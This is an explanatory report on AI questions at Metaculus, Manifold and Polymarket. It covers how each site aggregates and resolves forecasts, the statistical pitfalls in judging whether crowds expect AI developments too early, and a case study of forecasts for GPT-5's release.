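# AI questions on forecasting platforms that resolved later or lower than the crowd expected, 2023 to 2026

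## How Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket forecast AI events

Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket are well-known forecasting platforms, websites where members of the public estimate how likely future events are and somebody later checks what happened. Besides elections, wars and sport, all three host questions about artificial intelligence, such as when a company will release its next model, what score a system will reach on a test, or whether AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) will do a particular thing before the end of the year. Each site combines its users' estimates into one number, the crowd forecast, which journalists and researchers quote as a measure of what well-informed people expect.

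Some AI questions on Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket have resolved later or lower than the crowd forecast, and others earlier or higher. Finding out whether the crowd leans one way mostly requires counting these cases, but the sites produce forecasts and resolve questions differently, and both differences affect the count.

### Metaculus: a weighted median

Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading, and they can change or withdraw their forecasts until the question closes. The site publishes the median of the current forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, as the "community prediction". By default, it excludes forecasts from bots. The site hides the prediction for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts don't anchor later forecasters.

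The site's help page gives an example. On the first day, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the crowd forecast is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, which lowers the crowd forecast to the middle value, Bailey's 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, leaving Alex and Cedar, and the crowd forecast drops to 50%. On a question with few forecasters, some of the movement in the crowd forecast comes, as it does here, from people joining and leaving rather than changing their minds.

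Metaculus users compete for points, which are calculated with a scoring rule. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes this as a formula that takes "a prediction and an outcome" and returns a number. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists other incentives, including yearly leaderboards, medals and cash prizes in tournaments.

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, which means officially settling it under its written rules. Besides yes or no, they can resolve it as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened. Since April 2023 they have also been able to "annul" a question when the facts are clear but the question's rules don't cover them. Metaculus doesn't score ambiguous or annulled questions, so any tally of the crowd's errors leaves them out.

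### Manifold: play money and home-made questions

On Manifold, people trade shares using mana, a play money that users can buy but cannot turn back into cash. Every new account starts with 1,000 mana. A "yes" share pays 1 mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects to gain by buying at 0.50, and buying pushes the price up. A price of 75% means traders will stake up to 75 mana for a return of 100.

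Manifold first matches each bet with any standing offers from other users. The rest goes to an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and shifts it with every purchase. In a market with little mana (Manifold's play money) behind it, one large bet can move the price a long way, at least until somebody trades against it. Manifold also ran real-money "sweepstakes" markets for a time, but told its investors in March 2025 that it had shut them down and gone back to play money.

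Anyone can write a question on Manifold, and the creator normally resolves it. Moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional cases. The creator can also resolve a yes-or-no question to a percentage, and moderators can cancel a market and return the stakes. AI questions on Manifold therefore vary widely, and some depend on the creator's own opinion. One user's list of predictions for 2026 included "I will think that computer use has significantly improved since 2025", which only that user can judge. Traders put it at 87% in February 2026. The same list had an entry on whether at least three people would go on hunger strike against AI. In June 2026, months into trading, the creator specified that all three had to belong to a single strike. The original wording had left that open, and the clarification made a yes resolution harder to reach.

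### Polymarket: real money and an outside judge

Polymarket's traders use real money. A yes share pays $1 if the event happens, and its price comes from an order book, a public list of offers to buy and sell. The site displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price as the event's probability. In Polymarket's example, these are 34 and 40 cents, so the site displays 37%. Traders can't necessarily get that price, since a buyer pays 40 cents and a seller gets 34. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead, which may be old.

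Dubach, in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices was more than three times as wide in markets trading below 10 cents as in those trading around 50 cents. A displayed 6% chance of an AI launch is therefore a much rougher figure than a displayed 50%.

There is not yet good reason to trust a Polymarket price over a Metaculus median just because real money is behind it. A former technology chief of Metaculus analyzed Polymarket and its American rival Kalshi (Asterisk, 2026) and found that heavier trading went with greater accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, but found no significant relationship in shorter ones. Too few questions overlapped to compare the real-money sites with Manifold or Metaculus. The analyst also found only dozens of AI markets, with about $25 million of trading on which company would have the top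 model on a given date, and judged them too poor in quality to guide decisions.

Polymarket settles its questions through UMA, an "oracle", or service that reports facts about the outside world to a cryptocurrency payment contract. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others then have two hours to challenge it with a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the proposal stands. A challenge leads to a fresh proposal, and if somebody challenges that one too, holders of UMA's tokens debate the case for a day or two and vote. Settling a disputed market takes four to six days in all. Once the deadline in the question has passed, the vote can end in yes, no or an even split, according to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*.

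In votes to settle Polymarket disputes, voters in the minority lose tokens to the majority. Astral Codex Ten's January 2026 column *Mantic Monday* argues that this usually works because everybody wants to vote with the winning side, and the true answer is the easiest one for strangers to coordinate on. It counts one real failure, over a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, and attributes the other famous disputes to ambiguous rules. A Wall Street Journal investigation, published in Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that in nearly one in five disputes over a year, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. But a Polymarket spokeswoman told the newspaper that only 0.2% of contracts reach a vote.

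### Deadline, date and numeric questions

A deadline question is a yes-or-no question about whether something will happen by a given date. One example, from a 2026 list on Manifold, was whether the METR time horizon would exceed 40 hours that year. METR is a research organisation, and its time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes about half the time. In February 2026, traders priced this at 72%. Reading that price as a probability assumes that about 72 of every 100 statements priced at 72% will come true.

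Platforms often post a deadline series, a set of questions on whether the same event will happen by successive dates. Suppose the crowd gives a model a 20% chance of release by 15 March, 45% by 31 March and 60% by 15 April. The differences imply a 25% chance of release in the second half of March and 15% in the first half of April, with 40% left for later or never. The crowd's implied median release date is between 31 March and 15 April, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%.

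On a date question, forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates. One example is Metaculus' 2024 question about OpenAI's GPT-5, *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* The median of the final crowd forecast was 12 August 2025, with a quarter of the probability before 3 August and a quarter after 3 September. The crowd also put 5.5% on dates after 1 January 2026, where the question's date range ended. The question resolved to 7 August 2025, five days before the median and within the middle half of the forecast.

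That leftover 5.5% matters for late events. Metaculus calls such a range "open". If the event has not happened by the last date in the range, the question resolves as later than that date, with no record of how much later.

Numeric questions work the same way, with a quantity in place of a date. For example, forecasters might predict the best score of any AI model on a mathematics test as of 31 December. If the crowd's median is 60% and its quartiles are 50% and 70%, a best score of 52% would be below the median but unremarkable, while 20% would be surprisingly low.

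### Calibration, base rates and the Brier score

A crowd is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events happen. Metaculus reports that events it predicts at 70% happen roughly 70% of the time. That figure pools all topics, so a crowd could be well calibrated over thousands of questions and still forecast too high or too early on a few dozen about AI, because so few questions would barely change the overall result.

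The base rate is the share of comparable questions that resolved yes. If 4 of 20 earlier questions on whether a laboratory would release its next model within three months resolved yes, the base rate is 20%, and a forecaster needs a reason to start at 60% on the next one. Deciding which questions are comparable is usually the difficult part.

The Brier score measures accuracy. For each question, take the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and square it. The score is the average of the squares, and lower is better. Here are three invented questions:

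| Question | Crowd forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model released by June? | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Score above 50% on a test by June? | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Agent runs a shop at a profit by June? | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The three squares add up to 0.49, so their average is about 0.163. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. The Metaculus community prediction scored 0.108 over all questions that resolved in 2021, though that figure depends as much on the difficulty of the questions as on the skill of the crowd.

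Forecasters can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely. One of the three questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who gave each a 33% chance would have been perfectly calibrated. Their Brier score would have been 0.222, clearly worse than the crowd's.

The Brier score is also limited because it doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. In the table, the crowd expected 1.7 yes outcomes (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3) and got one. If forecasts of 20%, 40% and 70% had instead resolved no, yes and yes, the crowd would have expected 1.3 yes outcomes and got two, but the score would still be 0.163. Telling these cases apart requires the signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, without squaring.

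Any of these measures also depends on when one reads the forecast. Prices just before a deadline are usually close to the final answer. Asterisk's analysis took its readings 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled, and a crowd can look overconfident at one of these points but too cautious at another.

### What "below expectation" can mean

A date question resolves later than expected if the event happens after the crowd's median date, or has not happened by the end of the question's range. A numeric question resolves lower than expected if the value is below the crowd's median. In both cases, the result's percentile in the crowd's distribution shows how far it was from the median. Half of all results should fall on the late or low side of the median even if the crowd is perfectly calibrated.

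Deadline questions are harder to judge. If the crowd gives a launch a 30% chance and it doesn't happen by the deadline, the crowd has made no visible error, because it thought no was the more likely outcome. Even a well-calibrated crowd will see about one in ten of its 90% forecasts resolve no.

Only a group of questions can show that a crowd is biased. Ten questions forecast at 30% should yield about three yes outcomes. If they yield none, the crowd was either too optimistic or unlucky. If the forecasts were right, the chance of no yes outcomes is 0.7^10, or roughly 3%. With only three questions it would be 34%, so getting none would be very little evidence of bias. These calculations also assume that the questions are independent, which ten deadline questions about the same model are not, because a single delay can make them all resolve no.

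### One launch, two outcomes

The wording of a question can matter as much as the event. Take an invented company, Arbor, which is working on a model called Arbor 2, and two invented questions:

- Will Arbor announce Arbor 2 by 30 June?
- Will Arbor release Arbor 2 by 30 June? (The rules count a release only once the model is publicly available, so that anyone can sign up and use it.)

On 24 June, Arbor publishes a blog post with test results and gives forty partner firms access to the model. On 9 July, it opens the model to everybody. The announcement question resolves yes and the release question resolves no. If the crowd gave both an 80% chance on 10 June, it was slightly too cautious about the announcement and badly overconfident about the release of the same model.

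Many newspapers would have reported on 24 June that Arbor had "released" its model, and a trader who had read only the second question's title would have expected to be paid. Polymarket warns its users that a question's rules, not its title, determine how it resolves. Without the note in brackets, someone would have to decide whether access for forty firms counts as a release. On Metaculus the staff would decide, and on Manifold the question's author would. On Polymarket the decision could go to a vote of token holders.

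Disputes can also arise when an event happens before the deadline but the evidence appears after it. Polymarket users traded more than $60 million on whether MicroStrategy, a company that holds a lot of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. It sold 32 coins between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026), one side argued that the date of the sale should count, while Polymarket's official bulletin pointed out that nothing had confirmed the sale before the deadline. Traders challenged two proposals to resolve the market as no, and the case went to a vote. For date questions, Metaculus by default uses the day the event met the criteria, even if the proof arrives later. The same dispute could arise if an AI lab reached a record score in December and published it in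 January.

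## Choosing the questions and measuring the direction of error

A researcher should decide which questions to count, and when to read each forecast, before looking at how the questions resolved. Either choice can make the same crowd look too eager or too cautious.

### Count only questions whose deadline has passed

The hypothetical question "Will an AI system write a bestselling novel before 2030?" could resolve yes on any day, but it can resolve no only after 2029 ends. In a set of resolved questions collected in 2026, all questions of this kind will have resolved yes, because the ones that will resolve no are still open.

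Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, named this distortion and demonstrated it with a simulation. He generated 100,000 independent events, each with its own deadline and bell curve of possible dates. The simulated forecaster knew every curve exactly, so each forecast was the true probability that the event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann checked the forecaster's record at ten points in time. At each of the first nine, events had happened more often than the forecasts implied. The forecasts matched the observed frequencies only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

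Suppose a crowd forecasts 100 unrelated events, each with a 2.85% chance of happening in any month if it hasn't happened already. The true median wait is then 24 months, and the crowd correctly gives that as its median. After 12 months, about 29 events have happened (100 × (1 − 0.5^(12/24)) = 29.3), all before the crowd's median date. Someone who looks only at resolved cases will count 29 early arrivals and no late ones, and wrongly conclude that the crowd's forecasts were far too late.

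| Months since the forecasts | Events so far | Earlier than the median | Later than the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| 24 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 48 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 96 | 94 | 50 | 44 |

Even after four years, twice the median wait, two-thirds of the events on record are early ones.

Lehmann also found the bias in real forecasts. In August 2024 he collected 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with 435,259 forecasts on them. Thirty-five of the questions had deadlines still in the future, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in August 2021. All 35 had resolved yes. They made up 1.7% of the questions, but including them raised the frequency of yes outcomes, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. According to Lehmann, Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record, but anyone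 who downloads the raw data has to make the correction themselves.

This bias probably affects AI questions more than that small shift suggests, because many of them have distant deadlines. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an analysis of the site's data from March 2023, counted 199 questions in the artificial intelligence category. Only 50 had resolved, and the average resolution date for the category, actual or scheduled, was in 2050. The bias makes a crowd look too cautious and can hide a real tendency to expect events too soon.

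The remedy is to drop every question whose scheduled deadline is still ahead, even if it has already resolved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same rule for testing AI forecasting systems on past questions, keeping only those for which every possible resolution could have been checked by now. It reports that at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set had resolved early, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved. One of its examples is a question people could have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. By 2025 that question had resolved no, but it could not have resolved yes until 2026, when she would have turned 100. An AI question about whether something will last, such as whether a company will still have the top model in 2030, can also resolve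 no early. The deadline rule removes both early yes and early no resolutions.

Manifold's data feed makes the rule harder to apply. Its closing-time field shows the creator's chosen date or the resolution time, whichever is earlier, so it no longer shows the original deadline when a question resolves early. Creators can also move the closing date or reopen a closed market, according to Manifold's help page. The deadline therefore has to come from the question's wording.

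Some questions also stay unresolved long after their deadline. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found this when he studied AI questions on Metaculus in 2021. The person who had written many of the overdue questions told him they would resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but hadn't done so 18 months later. Leaving overdue questions out could bring the bias back, since people have more reason to report that something happened than that nothing did. It is safer to look up the outcome of each one and list separately those the platform hasn't settled.

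The difference in timing between an early yes and a late no can also affect the forecasts. On a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, a forecaster could enter nearly 100% at first, when the question can only resolve yes, and lower it later. Metaculus removes this incentive by giving a score of zero for every day between an early resolution and the scheduled close. Lehmann points out that forecasters who care more about points this year than in five years may still skew their forecasts towards early outcomes. That would be a real crowd error, and filtering questions by deadline wouldn't remove it.

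### Choose the questions before checking the outcomes

Collecting only the misses makes even a perfectly calibrated crowd look too optimistic. If such a crowd gives each of 200 launches a 70% chance of happening on time, about 60 will be late. A report could describe all 60 in detail, with dates and prices, and still mislead readers because it omits the 140 or so launches that happened on time.

To avoid this, a researcher needs a rule that picks questions without reference to their outcomes. For example, the researcher might include every yes-or-no question in Metaculus' AI category that opened after 1 January 2023, had a deadline before 4 December 2026 and had at least 20 forecasters by the time of the snapshot. This would include questions where the crowd said 5% and nothing happened. Dillon did something close to this in 2021, when he downloaded all 259 questions from Metaculus' AI category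 and its separate AI site, then sorted them by type.

News coverage is a poor way to find questions, because journalists mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues noticed this bias in question sets that researchers had written from news articles after the fact. Some questions were so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a named block in Detroit. Searching for articles about delayed AI models would bias the sample in the opposite direction, toward things that didn't happen on time.

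Filters that look harmless can also depend on the outcome. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an analysis from 2026, excluded markets that lasted less than seven days or drew fewer than three traders in total. A commenter objected that nobody knows either figure when making a forecast. The seven-day rule is the more serious problem here. Many questions that resolve within days probably do so because the event has happened, so excluding them removes yes outcomes and makes the remaining forecasts look too high. Filters can avoid this by counting only the traders present at the snapshot and measuring a question's length to its scheduled deadline.

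Answers also need to be coded consistently, or errors in the same direction can cancel each other out. A yes usually means that AI did more, or did it sooner, but it means the reverse for a question like "Will the record on this test still stand in December?" Dillon found three yes-or-no questions of that kind and flipped them, so that a 10% forecast became 90%. He also reversed the scale of some numerical questions, so that a low value always meant faster progress or less safety.

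### Count a deadline series as one event

When several questions differ only in their deadlines, one delay can produce several misses. Suppose a crowd gives a hypothetical model a 20% chance of release by 15 March, 45% by 31 March, 60% by 15 April, 70% by 30 April and 80% by 31 May, and the model comes out in June. The five forecasts add up to 2.75 expected yes outcomes, but all five questions resolve no.

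If the five questions were independent, the chance of five noes would be 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 1%. But all five resolve no if the release comes after 31 May, which the crowd gave a 20% chance. Treating the questions as independent therefore makes a moderately surprising delay look like strong evidence of bias. The questions on when the Chinese company DeepSeek would release its V4 model formed a series like this.

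Late releases can also attract more questions than punctual ones, because when a deadline passes without a launch, the platform or its users may add a question with a later date. A model released half a year late may end up with a dozen questions, most of them resolved no, compared with a few for a model released on time. A simple average over questions then gives the slowest launches the most weight.

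There are a few reasonable ways to count a series once. One is to average the errors within it and enter the average as a single result, which in this example is 55 percentage points too high. Another is to pick a single date by a rule set beforehand, such as the deadline whose price was nearest 50% at the snapshot. A third, which uses the most information, is to treat the whole series as a rough distribution over dates and ask where the actual release fell in it. Metaculus deals with the same problem in its tournaments by giving less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others, especially those it has posted as a group. A launch that appears on Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket also counts as one event, though the three crowds may deserve separate scores.

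### Fix the snapshot in advance

On a question that stays open for a year, the crowd's forecast might fall from 70% in January to 40% in June and 3% in December. If the event doesn't happen, someone could make the crowd look wrong by citing the January forecast, or right by citing the December one. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand at what point in a question's life to take the forecast, and use that point for every question.

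The choice of when to take the forecast makes a large difference to measured accuracy. For questions resolved up to mid-March 2023, Metaculus' track record page gave the crowd a Brier score of 0.092 on its default setting, which takes forecasts at the moment of resolution, when questions are easiest to predict. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported 0.126 for almost the same questions because it used the "all times" setting, which averages over the whole period that a question is open.

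Measuring the crowd forecast soon after a question opens is more likely to find large errors, because the crowd has seen the fewest relevant events by then. It also keeps nearly all the questions that resolve early in the sample. But few people may have forecast yet. In *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* prices three days after opening clustered around 50%, while only about 36% of markets on the site went on to resolve yes. The share was 32% for the 4,215 markets tagged "ai". Some of the apparent optimism may just reflect prices that nobody has moved. On Metaculus, a natural time for an early measurement is when the site first reveals the crowd forecast, which is also the default time for its "spot" scores.

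Dillon's AI study used the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way through each question. By then forecasters have had some time to arrive, and the answer usually isn't obvious yet. Some crowds were still small at that point, with a median of 39 predictions on questions from the main category and 12 on those from the AI site.

By the midpoint of a question's run, more people have forecast than at earlier points, and the crowd has seen half the evidence. But more of the questions that resolve yes early have already closed, so a midpoint reading over-represents questions on which nothing has happened so far.

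A forecast taken just before the deadline makes almost any crowd look more accurate than it was. If a company has announced nothing by 30 December, traders know that a launch by the 31st is unlikely, so the closing price won't show that they were too optimistic all year.

All four have to count forward to the scheduled deadline. Counting back from the day the question actually resolved uses knowledge that nobody had at the time, and the damage can be severe. Take the same 100 events as before, with a median wait of 24 months, and ask whether each will happen within 24 months. A perfect crowd starts at 50% and lowers its forecast month by month for events that haven't happened yet:

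| When to read the forecast | Questions still open | Average forecast | Share that resolve yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On opening | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter of the way to the deadline | 84 | 41% | 41% |
| Halfway to the deadline | 71 | 29% | 29% |
| Halfway to the actual resolution | 100 | 35% | 50% |
| Just before the actual resolution | 100 | 15% | 50% |

In the first three rows, the forecasts match the outcomes even though events that happened early have dropped out. In the last two, the same perfect crowd looks far too cautious because the forecast for each yes is taken just before the event, when the crowd least expects it, and the forecast for each no is taken near the deadline, when it has already fallen towards zero.

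The 2026 Manifold analysis took its later readings at the midpoint between creation and actual resolution and three days before resolution. Forecasts exceeded outcomes by about 8 percentage points soon after opening, 6 at the midpoint and 1 near the end. Timing the later readings from the actual resolution date would tend to shrink those figures, while the seven-day filter would tend to inflate all three. The 6,082 markets about people's New Year's resolutions for 2024 probably also contributed a good deal to the excess, since only 16% of them resolved yes. The author accepted the criticism and said that the post would go back to being a draft, so the three figures are at best a starting point for further research.

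An older study by Dillon, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, supports the general pattern. It looked at 798 resolved Metaculus questions on all subjects and at forecasts on another site, PredictionBook. On both sites, people overestimated the chance that things would happen, and this tendency seemed to grow with the time left until resolution, though Metaculus forecasts made less than a year out were very well calibrated. Early forecasts on AI questions could therefore be too high for reasons unrelated to AI. The best check is to compare them with forecasts made equally early on questions about other subjects.

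Averaging a market's price over a question's whole life can also make the market look underconfident when it wasn't. A market on whether a coin will land heads should be priced at 50% before the toss and at 100% or 0% afterwards. If it spends equal time before and after, its average price is 75% when the coin lands heads and 25% when it doesn't. Events with an average price of 75% then happen every time, even though the price was right at every moment. Manifold's *Calibration* page avoids averaging over time by sampling 2% of past trades on resolved questions with at least 15 traders. But that gives more weight to periods of heavy trading, so a busy afternoon after a rumour can count for more than a quiet month.

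For questions about AI launches, the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way from opening to deadline seems the most useful main measure, with the forecasts at the opening and the midpoint reported alongside it. If the crowd looks too optimistic at all three points, that result doesn't depend on which one is used.

### Compare expected and actual yes outcomes

Averaging the signed errors of many questions shows whether a crowd's forecasts tend to be too high or too low. A 70% forecast counts as +0.7 if the question resolves no and as −0.3 if it resolves yes, so a positive average means the crowd expected more yes outcomes than it got.

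Comparing the sum of the forecasts with the number of yes outcomes gives the same answer. In a 2021 study, for example, Dillon set aside four questions with little bearing on AI progress, which left 41 resolved questions of the form "Will this development occur by this date?" All had run for less than a year, with a median of 77 days. The crowd forecasts added up to 17.48 expected yes outcomes, and 11 occurred. The average forecast was therefore about 43%, 27% of the questions resolved yes, and the average signed error was (17.48 − 11) / 41, or about +16 percentage points.

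To see whether 11 is surprisingly low, we can treat each question as a coin with its own bias. With only two questions, forecast at 80% and 30%, the chance of no yes outcomes is 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, the chance of two is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%, and the chance of exactly one is the remaining 62%. The same calculation for many questions gives a Poisson binomial distribution. Dillon ran it for his 41 questions and found that if the forecasts were right, 11 or fewer yes outcomes would occur only 2.48% of the time. Including equally large surprises in the other direction would roughly double that figure.

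Dillon then repeated the test using the lower quartile of Metaculus forecasts on each question, the figure that a quarter of forecasters were below. These forecasts added up to 13.65, and the chance of 11 or fewer rose to 25%, so luck could easily explain the more sceptical forecasters' record. Dillon called the whole result weak evidence that the crowd leaned towards expecting things to happen.

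The Brier score would not have revealed this bias. It was 0.2027 for Dillon's questions, and a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts would have expected 0.2032. The crowd looked well calibrated by that measure, even though it expected more than 1.5 times as many developments as occurred.

*Winning by Peeking* (2026), a paper mainly about software that chooses machine-learning models, includes a more recent test on 178 resolved Polymarket markets from all over the site. For the 160 markets priced at 55% or less, the prices implied 60 yes outcomes, and 50 occurred. If each of those markets had a 37.5% chance of resolving yes, which was their average price, 50 or fewer would do so about 6% of the time. The paper treats the sample as too small to establish a bias. It also warns against quoting only the price band with the biggest gap, since the largest gaps were mostly in the bands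 with the fewest markets.

The Polymarket shortfall is in the same direction as the favourite–longshot bias, a pattern known from racetracks in which unlikely outcomes happen even less often than their prices imply. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites Page and Clemen's finding that calibration changes with both the price and the time left until settlement. A sample full of AI launches priced at 5% could therefore show a positive signed error because they are longshots. Reporting the error separately for low, middle and high forecasts helps distinguish this bias from optimism about AI.

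### Use percentile positions for dates and numbers

For date and numeric questions, the measure is the result's percentile in the crowd's forecast distribution. If the crowd is calibrated, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many questions. An average well above 50 on date questions means that events tended to happen later than the crowd expected, and an average well below 50 on numeric questions means that results tended to be lower than it expected. Chance alone can also move the average quite far from 50, since its standard deviation over ten independent questions is about 9 points.

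A series of questions about the same event with different deadlines places the outcome only within a range of percentiles. If the crowd gave a model a 45% chance of release by 31 March and a 60% chance by 15 April, a release on 10 April would fall between the 45th and 60th percentiles of the crowd's forecast. Events that haven't happened yet also give partial information. If the crowd gave a model an 80% chance of release by today and it hasn't come out, its release date will fall above the 80th percentile. Leaving that question out would remove one of the most delayed cases from the sample.

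Dillon's date questions show why this matters. There were 41, of which seven had resolved. Six of the seven resolved earlier than the crowd's median, and five of those six came before the 25th percentile. Taken alone, that looks like a crowd that was much too slow. But the other 34 events hadn't happened, so Dillon went back to all 41 and checked how likely the crowd had thought each one was to have happened by then:

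| Crowd's probability that it would have happened by then | Questions | Had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

For the 11 questions in the lower three rows, the crowd expected at least 5.75 events, even if every probability was at the bottom of its range, but only four had happened. The top row adds little evidence, because 30 questions at under 25% could imply anything from almost no events to seven. The direction of the error has reversed, and if anything, the crowd expected things too soon.

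The evidence is weak. Even with the lowest possible probabilities, four or fewer events would occur about 20% of the time. Judging by the comments on the question, one of the three missing events in the last row may also have been an unrecorded yes. But unlike the simple deadline filter, the method works while questions are still open. Lehmann also considers it better when forecasters have given probabilities for each intermediate date.

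On the numerical questions, by contrast, the crowd did not lean in either direction, but its ranges were much too narrow. Of the 16 questions that Dillon could classify by direction, eight resolved toward faster progress or more danger than the crowd expected, and eight resolved the other way. Only two answers fell in the middle half of the crowd's distribution, where about eight should have fallen. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do that badly about 0.2% of the time. Both of those answers were counts of research papers published in a year, which forecasters could project from earlier years.

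### Allow for questions that rise and fall together

All these probabilities assume that the questions are independent, and AI questions usually aren't. A shortage of chips can delay several companies at once, and a new training method can raise scores on a dozen tests in a month. In Dillon's sample, cryptocurrency mining drove up the price of graphics processors and pushed one result far outside the crowd's expectations. The same price rise could have affected any other question about hardware costs at the time.

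Correlation between outcomes makes the number of yes outcomes vary more, but it doesn't change how many a crowd should expect. If Dillon's 41 questions were independent, the number of yes outcomes would have a standard deviation of about 2.9. If every pair of outcomes instead had a correlation of 0.05, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the variance (the standard deviation squared) would be 1 + 40 × 0.05 = 3 times as large. The standard deviation would rise to about 5, and the chance of 11 or fewer yes outcomes would rise from 2.5% to roughly 12%. The 41 questions would then provide about as much information as 14 independent ones.

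Nobody knows how strongly the questions' outcomes are correlated, so Dillon described his probabilities as "more like lower bounds". Later tests have the same weakness. Metaculus' own 2023 review, for example, simulated outcomes for 64 AI questions as though each resolved independently. Grouping questions about the same event removes the worst of the problem. Questions about two models from the same company, or about one model's results on several tests, may also need grouping. To estimate how much luck could change the result, the researcher would then redraw whole groups instead of single questions.

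Grouping questions by company doesn't account for shocks that hit the whole industry. Paleka and colleagues note that many forecasts about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election, so a forecaster who simply guessed the winner could look very good or very bad on dozens of questions at once. They recommend testing over several separate periods, and moving the dates of both the forecasts and the outcomes, so that one hidden event can't affect every period. For AI questions, this means reporting the signed error separately for each year in which the crowd made its forecasts, even though each year's sample will be small.

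## Questions on the release of GPT-5, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Forecasters spent most of the 29 months in between predicting when GPT-5 would arrive, so their forecasts show how the crowd's error changed as the release approached. At the end of 2023, the crowd's expected date was almost a year too early. By early 2025 it was about a month too early, and in the last days before the release it was a few days too late.

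### After GPT-4

Metaculus opened its main question, *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), the day after GPT-4 came out. It eventually drew 1,229 forecasters, about eleven times as many as the later question on public availability. In December 2023, its median forecast was for an announcement in September 2024, and Manifold traders put the chance of a release before 2025 at 62%.

The crowd on a fourth platform, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, did not expect GPT-5 in 2023. Its final forecast on *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* (2023) was 2.27%, and the question resolved no.

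The crowd's date implied a wait of about 18 months after GPT-4. OpenAI had taken 8 months to get from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 15 more to reach GPT-3 and another 34 to reach GPT-4. A forecast that assumed GPT-5 would take as long as GPT-4 would have given 28 December 2025, which was 143 days too late but still much closer than the crowd's date. Past gaps were not a safe guide, though, because they had roughly doubled each time, and another doubling would have put GPT-5 in late 2028. People who defended the crowd's date argued that OpenAI couldn't wait years because ChatGPT had led Google and other rivals to compete with it.

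A conditional question on Metaculus, *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023), gives some idea of how sure the crowd was. Forecasters gave one date in case a deepfake attempt made major news in 2023 and another in case none did. When forecasting closed on 31 December 2023, one version had a median of 25 August 2024, with the middle half of the probability between 18 May 2024 and 10 February 2025 and 6.3% after 15 May 2026. The actual date fell somewhere between the 75th and 94th percentiles, which is late but not remarkably so.

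Another conditional question, which depended on whether a member of the US Congress would introduce a bill limiting language models before 2024, had a median of 17 November 2025, three months after the release. Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* and the deepfake version thus differ by about 15 months, and neither deserves much weight alone, although the deepfake version is close to the main question's median from the same month.

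### The deadlines of 2024

In March 2024 Business Insider reported that OpenAI was on track to release GPT-5 around the middle of the year, probably in summer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview posted on 18 March that he didn't know when GPT-5 would come out. He promised "an amazing new model this year" but said he didn't know what OpenAI would call it. Manifold quoted the interview on its AI dashboard.

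Metaculus opened its question on public availability ten days later, on 28 March. The nearest dated crowd forecasts are from the previous December and were still for 2024.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?* (2024) attracted 220 traders and resolved no on 1 September. Its creator had said that it would also resolve no if GPT-5 came out in April, because April isn't "mid-year", so a no on such a question doesn't necessarily mean that the event came late.

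Polymarket traders could bet on OpenAI announcing the completion of GPT-5 in the second, third or fourth quarter of 2024, or not at all that year. All three quarterly questions resolved no. Orrery, a tracker that restores closed Polymarket questions, records $354,200 of trading on *GPT-5 announced in Q3 2024?* and $571,900 on *GPT-5 announced in Q4 2024?*, but no price history for either. Without a price from well before the deadline, neither question counts as a miss.

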